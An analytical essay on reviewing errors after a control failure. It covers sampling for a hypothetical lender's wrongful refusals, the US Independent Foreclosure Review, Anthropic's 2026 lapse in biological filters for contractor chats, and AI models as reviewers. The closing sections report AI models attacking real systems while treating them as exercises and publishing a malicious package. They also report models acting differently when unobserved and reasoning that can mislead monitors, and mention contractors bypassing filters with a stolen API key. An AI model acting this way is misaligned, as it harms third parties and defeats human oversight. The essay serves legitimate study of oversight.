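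In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to another feature of the same system, which skips steps where the model uses no tools because such steps seem harmless. He argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of being checked. This advice also suits a lookback review, because the lender can only discover that it has wrongly classed some letters as harmless by reading a portion of that group.

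### When to widen the review

Judging by the sample in the lender's case, about 270 of the 9,000 unread letters are wrong refusals. The lender should have set the threshold for reading the rest before it saw the results, because managers who already know the results can choose a threshold that spares them the work.

The lender could write down beforehand that it will read the whole group if the estimated error rate exceeds half a per cent, and that if it finds an error whose cause is likely to affect other applicants, it will search for all of those applicants. It could also promise to repeat the work of any reviewer who misses too many of the planted letters. The right threshold depends on the harm an error does. Half a per cent may be tolerable for misspelt street names, but for refused loans it would mean 50 people wrongly refused in a group of 10,000.

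A stricter rule would require a full review if the sample contained even one wrong refusal. If the group contains 20 wrong refusals, a sample of 300 has only about a 45 per cent chance of including one, so more than half the time the lender would stop without a full review. If 3 per cent of the letters are wrong, the same sample is almost certain to trigger one.

An error rate of 30 in 1,000 letters is well above any threshold the lender could defend, so it should read the other 9,000. At about 520 a day, that takes a little over 17 working days. Sampling first added very little work, because staff would have had to read those 1,000 letters anyway.

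### Screening in two stages

An organisation can cover the whole set with less work by scanning every output quickly and having people read only what the scan flags. The scan might be a keyword search, a statistical rule or an AI model. Suppose the lender uses a model that flags 90 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Staff would then read about 1,570 letters, of which about 416 would be wrong. The table compares this with a simple sample and a full reading, using the same staff sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.98.

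| Method | Letters staff read | Wrong refusals found | Wrong refusals missed | Sound letters flagged by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 760 | 23 | 439 | 15 |
| Full reading | 12,000 | 370 | 92 | 231 |
| Scan, then reading | 1,570 | 333 | 129 | 23 |

The scan cuts the reading by 87 per cent and nearly eliminates the false alarms, but 37 more people go without a correction. The lender finds an error only if the scan flags the letter and staff then recognise the error, so the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. This assumes that staff are no better at judging the letters the scan flags than the rest. If the scan mostly misses errors that staff would have missed too, the result will be closer to that of a full reading.

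The figures for the scan are assumptions, and staff cannot confirm them by reading only the flagged letters, which would show how many flags were false but not how many wrong refusals the scan missed. To estimate that number, staff have to read some of the 10,430 letters that the scan passed. If the assumptions are right, about 46 of those letters are wrong, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain four or five on average. A sample of 300 could easily contain none, and that result would still be consistent with about 100 wrong letters among the 10,430.

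Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. Its routine internal monitoring also has a second stage, which filters alarms before staff see them. Staff then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz reports that this filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. He thinks this is probably acceptable if the losses are close to random, but a real problem if they follow a pattern or if a model can learn to trick the filter.

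That standard is fair for monitoring, where the company has several chances to notice a model that misbehaves repeatedly. It is much too lenient for redress, because an applicant who was wrongly refused once has only one chance of being found. A filter that discards most genuine cases at random will probably discard that one.

### The contractor conversations that Anthropic's filters missed

People cannot feasibly read all 133 million exchanges affected by a control failure at Anthropic. At a minute each, reading them would take one person more than a thousand working years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which disclosed the failure in August 2026, describes automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters had been off on the platforms where contractors from outside vendors converse with the company's models and rate their answers.

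*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters did not run on any of the contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of which conversations the filters would have stopped and had to go back to the transcripts.

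Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything that people had typed during those months for harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful material. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random transcripts from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations had content that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

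Scanning everything was the right choice, because misuse of this kind would be extremely rare and even one case could matter. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 100 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, staff would have had to read about four million exchanges chosen at random and find no dangerous ones.

Reviewers read all of the 62 transcripts, so the evidence for that group is as reliable as their judgment. The evidence is weaker for the red-teaming group. Reviewers read 30 of its 378 transcripts and found them all clean, but the group could still contain as many as about 35 concerning ones. Someone with bad intentions could easily hide in this group, since asking for dangerous material was the job. In a footnote that The Next Web describes, Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming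 role would have been enough. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a small task compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

The larger uncertainty is about the transcripts that the scan did not flag. The Next Web and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* both describe staff reading flagged transcripts, but neither mentions a sample of the others or a test of how much the scan would miss. Anthropic may have done either. The result is hard to interpret without such a test. If there were *K* dangerous conversations and the scan had an independent chance *s* of flagging each one, it would miss all of them with probability (1 − *s*)ᴷ. At 95 per cent confidence, finding none would therefore rule out more than one dangerous conversation if the scan catches 80 per cent of them, more than four if it catches 50 per cent, and more than 28 if it catches 10 per cent.

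Sampling unflagged letters is a good way for the lender to measure what the scan misses, because wrong refusals are fairly common. Anthropic would have learned little about the rate of misuse from such a sample, since 300 clean transcripts could not rule out misuse in 1 per cent of all unflagged transcripts. The sample might still have exposed a crude fault, such as a scan that failed on conversations in some languages. A more direct way to measure *s* would be to plant test conversations written by biologists who know how a careful person would disguise the request.

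The independence assumption is also doubtful, because someone who spreads a project over many innocent-looking conversations could escape the scan every time. Elsewhere, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the company wants to keep customer data for 30 days because the steps of a weapons project may look harmless one by one and suspicious only in sequence. If the scan judged each conversation separately, it had the weakness that longer retention is meant to fix. Scanning all of each contractor's transcripts together would have addressed this.

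Anthropic's reassurance rests partly on the conversations being mostly short, because it believes that serious help with a weapon requires sustained use. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a person stuck on one particular obstacle might need only a single answer. Even if most conversations were short, a few could have been long. The review is good evidence that contractors did not openly misuse the models on a large scale, but it is much weaker evidence against misuse by one skilled and patient person, the kind of user the filters most needed to stop.

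In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited another flaw in the same platforms to obtain an API key, a credential that gives a program direct access to the models. With it they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the same day and, according to Mowshowitz, checked the logs of what the contractors had done. Because these contractors had already broken the rules to get access, a reviewer has good reason to treat their conversations as a separate stratum and read every one.

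## What happened when US regulators ordered a review of foreclosures?

In 2011, US bank regulators ordered a review of foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, after learning that staff had signed the paperwork without checking it. More than 4 million borrowers were eligible. By November 2012, the mortgage companies had paid their consultants about $2 billion and no borrower had received anything. The regulators then ended the review at nearly all of the companies and had them pay every eligible borrower, whether or not anyone had found an error in their case.

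### Signing without reading

Mortgage servicers are companies that collect payments on home loans and carry out foreclosures when borrowers fall behind. In some US states they must foreclose through a court, and they may support their case with affidavits, sworn statements in which an employee vouches for facts such as the amount owed. The control is that the employee checks those facts before signing.

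In September 2010, allegations emerged that several servicers had improper signatures on their foreclosure documents. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) describes the practice, known as *robo-signing*, as bank employees or contractors automatically signing paperwork without verifying its details. An unread affidavit looks the same as a checked one, so a judge could not easily tell that the signer had skipped the check. Many of the unread affidavits may have been accurate, since plenty of borrowers had stopped paying. Others may have concealed an inflated debt or a foreclosure on somebody whom bankruptcy law protected.

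Several servicers stopped foreclosures across the country. Federal bank regulators then inspected 14 servicers and found critical weaknesses in how they prepared documents and supervised outside lawyers. According to OCC (2011), this inspection could not provide a reliable estimate of how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The regulators ordered a larger review to find out how much harm had followed the control failure.

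### How the review worked

The April 2011 orders required each of the 14 servicers to hire an independent consultant approved by the regulators. Two more servicers received similar orders later. The consultants had to examine foreclosure actions on borrowers' main homes in 2009 and 2010, identify the people who had lost money through the servicer's errors, and recommend redress. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) lists the regulators' goals as finding as many harmed borrowers as possible, treating borrowers in similar situations alike, and helping to restore confidence in the mortgage market.

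The Independent Foreclosure Review covered much more than signatures. Among other things, consultants had to check whether the servicer could document who owned the loan, whether its fees were reasonable, and whether it had sold a home while considering the borrower's request for easier loan terms. That breadth made sense for redress, because a borrower who paid an unlawful fee has a fair complaint whether or not anyone read the affidavit. But it meant that the failure of one control led to an audit of nearly everything the servicers had done to struggling borrowers in two years.

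Borrowers who thought they had suffered a loss could ask for a review, and consultants had to examine every request. The consultants also selected roughly 300,000 files themselves. They took every file in three categories where the regulators expected many errors: borrowers in bankruptcy, members of the armed forces with special legal protection, and cases that a government agency had referred to the servicer. They mostly drew samples from other categories, such as loans handled by a particular law firm.

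The regulators received more than 510,000 requests, which may include duplicates and requests from ineligible people, but about seven in eight eligible borrowers did not request a review. GAO had found that the early letters and forms might be too complex for many readers and gave too little information about what a borrower could receive. The regulators had not tested the materials for readability and had done little to find out which groups were not responding. They later added a plain-language guide, published possible payment amounts, and advertised through minority media and community leaders.

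The regulators also moved the deadline three times, from April to 31 December 2012. Only about 160,000 borrowers had applied by the end of April, and more than 135,000 requests arrived in roughly the last four weeks. The extensions let many more people apply, but consultants did not know how many files they would have to read. Borrowers who applied when the process opened in November 2011 received nothing about their case except an acknowledgement until September 2012.

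### Samples that assumed no errors

The regulators asked for samples with 95 per cent confidence and a precision of 3 percentage points. They did not tell the consultants what error rate to assume, although the sample size depends on it. Consultants assumed zero in eight of the 14 sampling plans, 3 per cent in three, and 10 per cent in the other three.

The zeros resulted partly from the sampling method. The regulators had recommended the OCC's sampling handbook, which generally assumes that an examiner will find few errors or none. That assumption is reasonable for confirming that a well-run loan portfolio is sound. It was an odd starting point for this review, which the regulators had ordered because they had already found serious weaknesses, and they expected consultants to find errors.

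By the rule of three, finding no errors in 100 files is enough to show that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. A consultant who expects an error rate of 10 per cent and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points needs nearly four times as many files. So some consultants planned to read about 100 loans in a category, and others about 370.

The consultants also disagreed about when to look further. One would do more work on a category after finding a single error, and another only after finding five. Suppose that 1 per cent of the loans in a category of 50,000, the size of the largest, involved an error, affecting 500 borrowers. If the first consultant read 100 loans, the chance that the sample contained at least one error would be about 63 per cent. If the second read 370, the chance that it contained at least five would be only about 31 per cent. The larger sample would measure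 the error rate better, but the second consultant would be about half as likely to search further for the affected borrowers.

Small samples also gave consultants few errors to study. Consultants were supposed to work out what the files with errors had in common and then search for similar files, which is hard to do with only one error in 100 files. GAO concluded that larger first samples might have helped consultants find harmed borrowers sooner, because they would have given consultants more errors to study and might have avoided several rounds of sampling.

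The regulators also had no objective way to decide when a consultant had done enough. Federal Reserve staff expected the consultants to continue until their samples turned up no more errors, but many errors can easily remain in the unread files even when a sample has none. GAO suggested comparing the number of harmed borrowers a consultant had found with an estimate from a random sample of all the servicer's borrowers. If the lender's random sample gives an estimate of about 460 wrong refusals and its searches have found 150, the lender should keep looking. Most of the consultants planned such a sample, but the samples ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans, and nobody had designed them for this purpose.

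### Long files and changing rules

Some files held 50 documents and more than 2,000 pages. To review the files, consultants wrote lists of mostly yes-or-no questions based on state and federal law and the rules of loan modification programmes. One consultant had about 2,600 questions and another had 16,000. A full review of one file could take 50 hours, although many files needed only a partial review.

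Each consultant wrote its own questions because the regulators had not required a common set. The regulators argued that the servicers' records and borrowers differed too much for a single process. Those differences explain why the consultants could not all search for files in the same way, but they are a weaker reason for letting the consultants interpret the same law separately. More than ten law firms advised the consultants, and the firms often disagreed about what a state required. Some consultants checked whether servicers had followed county and court rules, while others generally did not.

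The regulators issued 29 joint pieces of guidance between May 2011 and October 2012, while the work was under way. Consultants said that changes to the guidance forced them to write new questions, retrain reviewers and redo files. The guidance also left important points open. For example, fees had to be "reasonable" and "customary". One consultant compared them with what several servicers had charged, while others used only the guidelines of the investors who owned the loans.

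Some of the difficulty was unavoidable. One consultant had to apply 28 changes that the Treasury had made to its main loan modification programme within two years. But the regulators could have consulted the Treasury's compliance staff and housing counsellors before the reading began, or tested the questions on a few files. GAO's criticism that better planning would have prevented some of the delay is convincing, because much of the rework came from definitions that somebody had to settle anyway.

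The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012, according to an OCC memorandum that GAO cites. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Safety and Soundness* (2014), an audit of the OCC's work, puts the total at about $2 billion by November.

The two audit offices disagree about how much the consultants had finished for this money. The Treasury Office of Inspector General reports that the consultants had completed fewer than 400 of 654,000 planned reviews by December 2012. GAO reports that they had completed about 14 per cent of the files at the servicers that settled in January 2013. The offices may have defined a completed review differently, since consultants tested each file in several parts and only later combined the results. GAO's figure is probably more reliable because GAO breaks it down by servicer, using data the consultants submitted after the work stopped.

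### Why the error rates are hard to compare

GAO published preliminary results for 11 servicers without naming them. The table's error rate is the share of completed reviews in which the consultant found an error that had cost the borrower money.

| Servicer | Planned reviews completed | Error rate in completed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0% | None available |
| B | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| C | 0.9% | 8.9% |
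| D | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| E | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| F | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| G | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| H | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| I | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| J | 26.1% | 3.3% |
| K | 57.3% | 23.9% |

Servicer K's error rate is about 40 times Servicer I's, but the rates are not a reliable comparison of how the two treated borrowers, because the consultants had read different kinds of file. Some had started with the samples and others with borrowers' requests, and the error rates in the two groups could differ greatly. At Servicer G, the consultant found costly errors in 19 to 25 per cent of the sampled files but in less than 1 per cent of the requested ones. At Servicer I, the rates were about 1 per cent or less in the sampled files and 18 to 26 per cent in the requested ones. Servicer I's consultant had completed only about 1 per cent of the requested reviews, so the low overall rate is very weak evidence about the borrowers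 who had complained.

The consultants also used different questions and had different standards for reasonable fees, so two servicers with identical files could have received different error rates. They had deliberately chosen many files from categories where they expected problems, so even a completed set of samples would have needed further calculation to give the error rate for all of a servicer's borrowers.

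Servicer K's result deserves the most attention. Its consultant had finished reviewing nearly all the sampled files and found costly errors in about 27 per cent of those with foreclosures still in progress and 16 per cent of those with completed foreclosures. These files may not have been typical, but this servicer clearly had serious problems.

Combining the servicers' results does not solve the problem. The OCC used an overall rate of 6.5 per cent when it negotiated with them. The Nation's opinion article *Foreclosure Review Report Shows That the OCC Continues to Bury Wall Street's Bodies* criticizes another OCC figure, 4.2 per cent, for mixing incompatible data. This criticism is sound and applies equally to the 6.5 per cent. Both figures describe the files that consultants happened to have finished, so neither is a reliable estimate for more than 4 million borrowers.

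### Replacing the review with payments

By late 2012 the regulators expected the review to take at least another one to two years and cost at least another $2 billion. The servicers would then have paid consultants about $4 billion in total to work out which borrowers were owed money. The OCC estimated that borrowers would receive about $1.2 billion if the error rate was 6.5 per cent.

The OCC began negotiating in November, and in January 2013 the regulators announced agreements with 13 servicers. Two more followed that summer. Together the 15 agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion in foreclosure prevention, such as easier loan terms. Borrowers did not have to give up their right to sue.

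At 14 of the 15 servicers, cash payments depended on a borrower's category instead of on a finding of harm. Regulators defined 11 categories, ranked roughly by how serious any error would have been. Servicers used computer programs to put each borrower in the highest category that matched the data. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000, and borrowers in the top categories could also receive lost equity and interest. About 1,200 people received the $125,000, most of them members of the armed forces. The largest category, with 1.2 million people, was borrowers whose servicer had approved their request for easier loan terms. They received $300, or $500 if they had asked for a review. In most other categories, asking for a review doubled the payment.

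The amounts were only loosely related to individual losses. An OCC official told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that setting them was "more of an art than a science". Under the original plan, someone who lost a home while keeping to a trial agreement on new loan terms could have received up to $125,000 plus equity, minus certain missed payments. Under the new plan, the same person received $25,000, or $50,000 if they had requested a review.

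Even with the categories, different servicers could pay very different amounts for the same case. GAO describes a hypothetical member of the armed forces who lost a home to foreclosure but whose servicer had not broken the special rules protecting service members. One servicer would have paid this person $125,000 because it put everyone covered by those rules in the top category. A second would have had a consultant read the file and then paid $300. A third would have paid $3,000 because its unreliable data led it to choose a higher category than the facts justified. The letter with the cheque did not tell borrowers which category they were in, and they could not appeal.

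The payments were fast, however. The paying agent issued nearly 89 per cent of the cheques in April 2013, three months after the first agreements. About 96,000 cheques were too small, so the agent sent another $45 million in May to correct them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review Final Report* (2019), borrowers eventually cashed cheques worth more than $3.5 billion in the first distribution, nearly 91 per cent of the money available.

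The $6 billion in foreclosure prevention was worth much less than it sounds. A servicer that eased the terms of a $235,000 loan could count the whole $235,000 towards its obligation, however small the benefit to the borrower. It could also count a sale in which the borrower lost the home. The regulators did no analysis to set the total, and four of the seven servicers that GAO asked expected to reach their share through what they were already doing. One servicer reported that in the first six months it changed the terms of loans worth about seven times its entire obligation. Help that a servicer would have given anyway is hard to regard as redress for past errors.

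### The two servicers that continued

EverBank and OneWest did not join the January 2013 agreements, partly because their reviews were further along. EverBank's consultant finished reviewing the requested files and the first samples, and completed some further work. But checking the fees charged to borrowers threatened to prolong the review considerably, and EverBank settled in August 2013.

The OCC based EverBank's payments on the review's results because there were enough of them to use. Borrowers whose files contained a costly error received the amount set for that error or $1,050, whichever was higher. The 78 per cent of borrowers whose files nobody had reviewed received a flat $1,050. EverBank paid about $37 million in total, more than it would have owed if the regulators had used its share of all eligible borrowers, as they did for the other servicers. The case shows that a partial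 review can identify some people for individual redress without leaving the rest with nothing. It does not show that the other servicers paid too little, because EverBank was only one small servicer and most of its borrowers received a flat sum.

OneWest, which had 192,000 eligible borrowers, never settled. Its consultant first reviewed about 28,500 loans, then tested more in the categories with many errors. OneWest began to pay harmed borrowers in March 2014, 11 months after the first settlement cheques went out to other servicers' borrowers. The Federal Reserve confirms that OneWest finished the review, so a review of this kind was possible, at least for a servicer with about 4 per cent of the borrowers. But OneWest's progress suggested to OCC staff that the larger servicers would have needed at least two more years.

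### Was ending the review justified?

Critics doubted from the beginning that the review was independent. Naked Capitalism's *“Independent” Foreclosure Review Error Rate Vastly Higher Than Previously Admitted* objects that the servicers chose and paid the reviewers, subject to the OCC's approval. In May 2012, the OCC dismissed one consultant over its independence. An earlier audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General had found that the OCC did not comprehensively test individual reviews to see whether consultants were working objectively and consistently. This left the regulators poorly placed to rule out that consultants had hidden errors, though it does not prove that any did, and the consultant at Servicer K reported a great many.

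The Nation also accuses the regulators of letting consultants define harm for themselves and of not counting missing documents as errors. The first charge is partly right. Consultants had a common list of errors and payments, but they wrote their own tests and had to decide some kinds of redress case by case. The second charge conflicts with GAO's account that the regulators told consultants in March 2012 to treat missing key documents as servicer errors. The regulators had not yet decided what to pay borrowers for these errors, so consultants either waited or improvised.

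Ending the work early also meant losing much of what it had found. The consultants wrote no final reports, although the regulators interviewed them and kept the right to see their material. One team of bank examiners told GAO that it could not judge how widespread the problems were because so few files had been fully reviewed. The consultants did confirm that servicers had foreclosed on people in bankruptcy and on people still applying for easier terms, as the regulators had suspected since 2010.

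The regulators' best argument for settling was speed. By 2013, a family that had lost its home in 2009 had already waited four years, and might have found a cheque then more useful than a precise answer in 2015. The regulators could also defend the size of the settlement, because GAO recalculated the likely payments under different assumptions and found that the $3.9 billion was generally within a reasonable range.

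| Assumption | Estimated amount |
|---|---|
| Payments to borrowers at a 0.6% error rate | $0.3 billion |
| Payments to borrowers at a 6.5% error rate | $1.2 billion |
| Payments to borrowers at a 23.9% error rate | $3.7 billion |
| 13 more months of review, plus money set aside for borrowers | $3.3 billion |
| 24 more months of review, plus money set aside for borrowers | $5.4 billion |

The first three rows support the regulators. Even if every servicer had been as bad as Servicer K, borrowers as a group would have received slightly less from the review than from the settlement. The last row is less favourable. OCC staff thought the review was likely to take two more years, in which case the servicers saved about $1.5 billion by settling. The OCC also agreed not to fine them for the past practices covered by the orders, although the Federal Reserve later imposed penalties of about $1.1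 billion on the companies it supervised.

Even if the $3.9 billion total was reasonable, it was badly distributed. If 6.5 per cent of the 4.4 million borrowers had suffered a loss, the money would have been enough to pay each of them about $13,600. Spread over everyone, it averaged less than $900. The regulators acknowledged that some people who had lost nothing received money, and that some who had wrongly lost a home received far less than the review would have given them. By the end of 2012 the regulators probably had no better choice for most servicers, but they were in that position largely because they had started a huge review before deciding what counted as an error, how to look for it and when to stop.

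### What would recur in a review of AI outputs

Much of the cost of the foreclosure review came from reading files, which is where AI could have helped most. A model could have checked every file against every question, and when the guidance changed, it could have answered the new questions with no need to retrain staff. Reading all the files would have made the disputes over 100 or 370 loans much less important. It would also have weakened the case for a settlement, which rested on how long the consultants still needed. People would still have had to confirm the errors and measure how many the model missed, but they could have started with the files most likely to contain errors.

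Automated processing has its own risks. The servicers' programs sorted about 4 million people into payment categories in three months, but errors in running them initially left thousands of one servicer's loans in the wrong category. Another servicer had excluded more than 6,000 borrowers because of faulty bankruptcy data, and a third had left out a subsidiary's customers. Examiners and the servicers' own auditors found these faults before the cheques went out. A mistaken instruction to an AI model can likewise affect every file with the same feature, whereas a tired reviewer may misjudge only one. Such mistakes are easier to correct once noticed, because the model can run again.

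Other failures would have happened whether people or AI models read the files. A model cannot recover a lost document or decide for the regulators what a customary fee is. If 14 consultants had given 14 models different instructions, the results would still have been inconsistent, though they would have come sooner. The servicers would still have chosen and paid the consultants, and borrowers would still have waited for news if nobody had planned to write to them.

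The lender is unlikely to face the delays and mounting costs that led the regulators to end the foreclosure review at most servicers. It has one set of lending rules and 12,000 letters, which its staff can read in about 23 working days. But it could easily repeat the regulators' mistake with definitions. Suppose the system misread the income of an applicant who would have been refused on another ground. One reviewer may call the refusal wrong because it relied on a false figure, while another may accept it because the result would have been the same. If the lender takes two weeks to settle the question, staff will have to reconsider about 5,200 letters. It would do better to give the same 50 letters to several reviewers on the first day, compare their answers, and write a rule for each disagreement before anyone reads the rest.

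## Who should carry out the review, and can an AI do it?

The staff who ran the lender's system in March know it best. They can explain why a refusal has two dates, or which branches use an older form. But they installed the update of 3 March, and every wrong refusal they find will count against them. A regulator's inspector has less reason to hope the review finds no errors, but may need weeks to learn what the staff could explain in an afternoon.

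| Reviewer | What it knows | What it gains from a clean result | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that ran the system | The software, the data and their quirks | It escapes blame and extra work | Its own managers |
| A separate internal team | The company's rules and records, but less about the software | It spares its employer cost and embarrassment | Senior executives, or the board if the team reports there |
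| A paid outside firm | Review methods and similar cases elsewhere, but only the records the client hands over | It keeps a client who may hire it again | The client, unless the contract or a regulator prevents this |
| A regulator or its appointee | The law, other companies' failures and any records it can demand | It avoids questions about why its supervision missed the problem | Courts, and senior officials who want the matter closed |

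It is usually easier to fill gaps in a reviewer's knowledge than to remove a reviewer's interest in the result. The team that ran the system can answer the reviewer's questions without deciding which refusals were wrong. In the foreclosure review, the mortgage servicers paid their own consultants, and doubts about the consultants' independence remained even though regulators had approved each one. A separate internal team may be just as dependent if it reports to the executive who bought the software.

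An organisation can also use more than one reviewer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of harmful autonomous actions by the company's models, and Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

### What reviewers should not know

Knowing how serious the harm was can bias even an independent reviewer. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was, on average, 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

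Knowing what happened later could bias the lender's reviewers in either direction. If the file shows that an applicant defaulted on another loan in June, the March refusal looks wise, even if nothing in the application justified it. If the applicant lost a home, the same refusal looks careless. The lender can prevent most of this bias by removing everything dated after the decision and giving reviewers the lending rules as they stood in March.

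The system's own decision is harder to hide. People tend to anchor on a machine's judgement, so reviewers should decide each application before they see the letter. But if they know that every output in the affected set is a refusal, they already know what the system decided. The lender could mix in some of the 28,000 approvals and remove the decision from every file. Adding 4,000 would increase the reading by a third, though, and a reviewer who always guessed "refused" would still be right about the system's decision three times in four.

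It would be cheaper to first test how much the letters influence reviewers. One group could read 500 refusals and 500 approvals without the letters, and another could read the same files with them. The 500 refusals would contain only about 19 wrong ones, too few for a useful comparison, so the lender should add refusals it already knows to be wrong. If the group with the letters misses many more of these, the lender should hide the letters throughout the review.

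### How medical lookbacks are designed

Hospitals have similar problems when they re-examine old scans and samples. Guidance from Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the country's public health care, divides a look-back review into three stages. The hospital first assesses the risk and decides whether it needs a review. It then does an audit to identify the people exposed and those who may have been harmed, and finally recalls patients who need new tests or treatment.

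In 2018 the Irish government asked the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in London to review the screening of women who later developed cervical cancer. The college reported in 2019 on 1,038 women. Its experts disagreed with the original screening result for 308 of them, about 30 per cent. For 159 of the 308, they thought the screening programme had missed a chance to prevent the cancer or find it earlier.

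The college had not done the original screening, so its experts had little reason to defend the results. But they knew that the women had developed cancer. Someone who knows this may look harder at a faint abnormality that a competent screener, working through hundreds of mostly healthy samples, could reasonably have passed. The 30 per cent therefore measures how often experts with hindsight disagreed with the original results, and may overstate how often the screeners fell below a reasonable standard. The usual way to reduce this bias is to mix in samples from healthy women without telling the experts which are which.

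Many breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If the lender did the same, with readers as accurate as those who reviewed its sample and whose mistakes were independent, the first two readers would disagree about roughly 600 of the 12,000 letters. After a third reader settled those, the lender would have found about 414 of the 462 wrong refusals and wrongly flagged about 14 sound letters. A single reader would find about 370 of the wrong refusals and wrongly flag about 231 sound letters.

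This improvement takes about 24,600 readings instead of 12,000. Nearly all of the extra work is the second reading, where an AI could help most.

### How well AI models judge other models

An AI model could read the lender's 12,000 letters in hours, apply the same instructions to each one, and start again if the lender changed a rule. But it would be a good reviewer only if it made different mistakes from the system that wrote the letters.

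Choosing a reviewing model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to share errors, but the larger and more accurate models also did so across developers.

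Models also tend to prefer their own answers, which is not always bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues separated bias from deserved preference by using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Better models were generally better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was deserved. The preference was harmful when a model had answered a question wrongly and still preferred its own answer. Letting models reason at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

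Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may judge better. But a lookback review searches for outputs that the system got wrong, and a model judges its own work least reliably when that work is wrong.

Shared errors can also make a reviewing model look better than it is. Suppose half of the 462 wrong refusals come from a misunderstanding that the reviewing model shares, such as treating a second job as a sign of unstable income. If the model catches 20 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the others, it finds about 254 and misses 208. But if the lender tests it only on errors that staff invented, it may appear to catch 90 per cent of all errors. The test should therefore include real mistakes by the system.

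The reviewing model should also work without the refusal letter, because the letter's reasoning may persuade it. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it studied the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. During the run, the model repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model individual results it had received, without the steps that led up to them. The copies were much more likely to treat the results as signs of a real system. So a second copy of a model may catch some of the first copy's mistakes if it does not start from the first copy's reasoning.

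### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review a draft of the company's *Risk Report*, which assessed Mythos 5 and other Anthropic models. The company gave the copy access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The review began with a conflict-of-interest disclosure: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

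The review described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but criticised it on three points. One section was more reassuring than the full record supported. The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, and that mechanism had failed repeatedly. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about how the company's models behave. The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the company's risk rating.

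Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but released the report anyway. Claude could find problems but had no power to delay publication. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could demand an outside audit of these reports but had not.

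A person could hardly have searched that much material in 24 minutes, and the criticisms were specific enough for others to check, so the review is useful as a list of leads. Its overall verdict is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic had trained the reviewer. In later tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm from its actions when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The company published this review, so the model may have had a similar reason to be guarded.

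### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In its July account, Anthropic described the three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated the systems they attacked as part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. It had reservations because Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real, but it was somewhat encouraged that the newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

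By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational security failure and two alignment problems. In its fuller assessment of 9 September, it called the behaviour misaligned. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could cause harm.

The change came from further tests, in which Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in their runs, altered the evidence they saw, and watched what they did next. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attack, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious.

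The other two models reacted differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the encouraging result in July may have been luck.

Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It said it made this mistake, and missed the transcripts, because it wanted to disclose quickly. A model's stated reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor that reads it.

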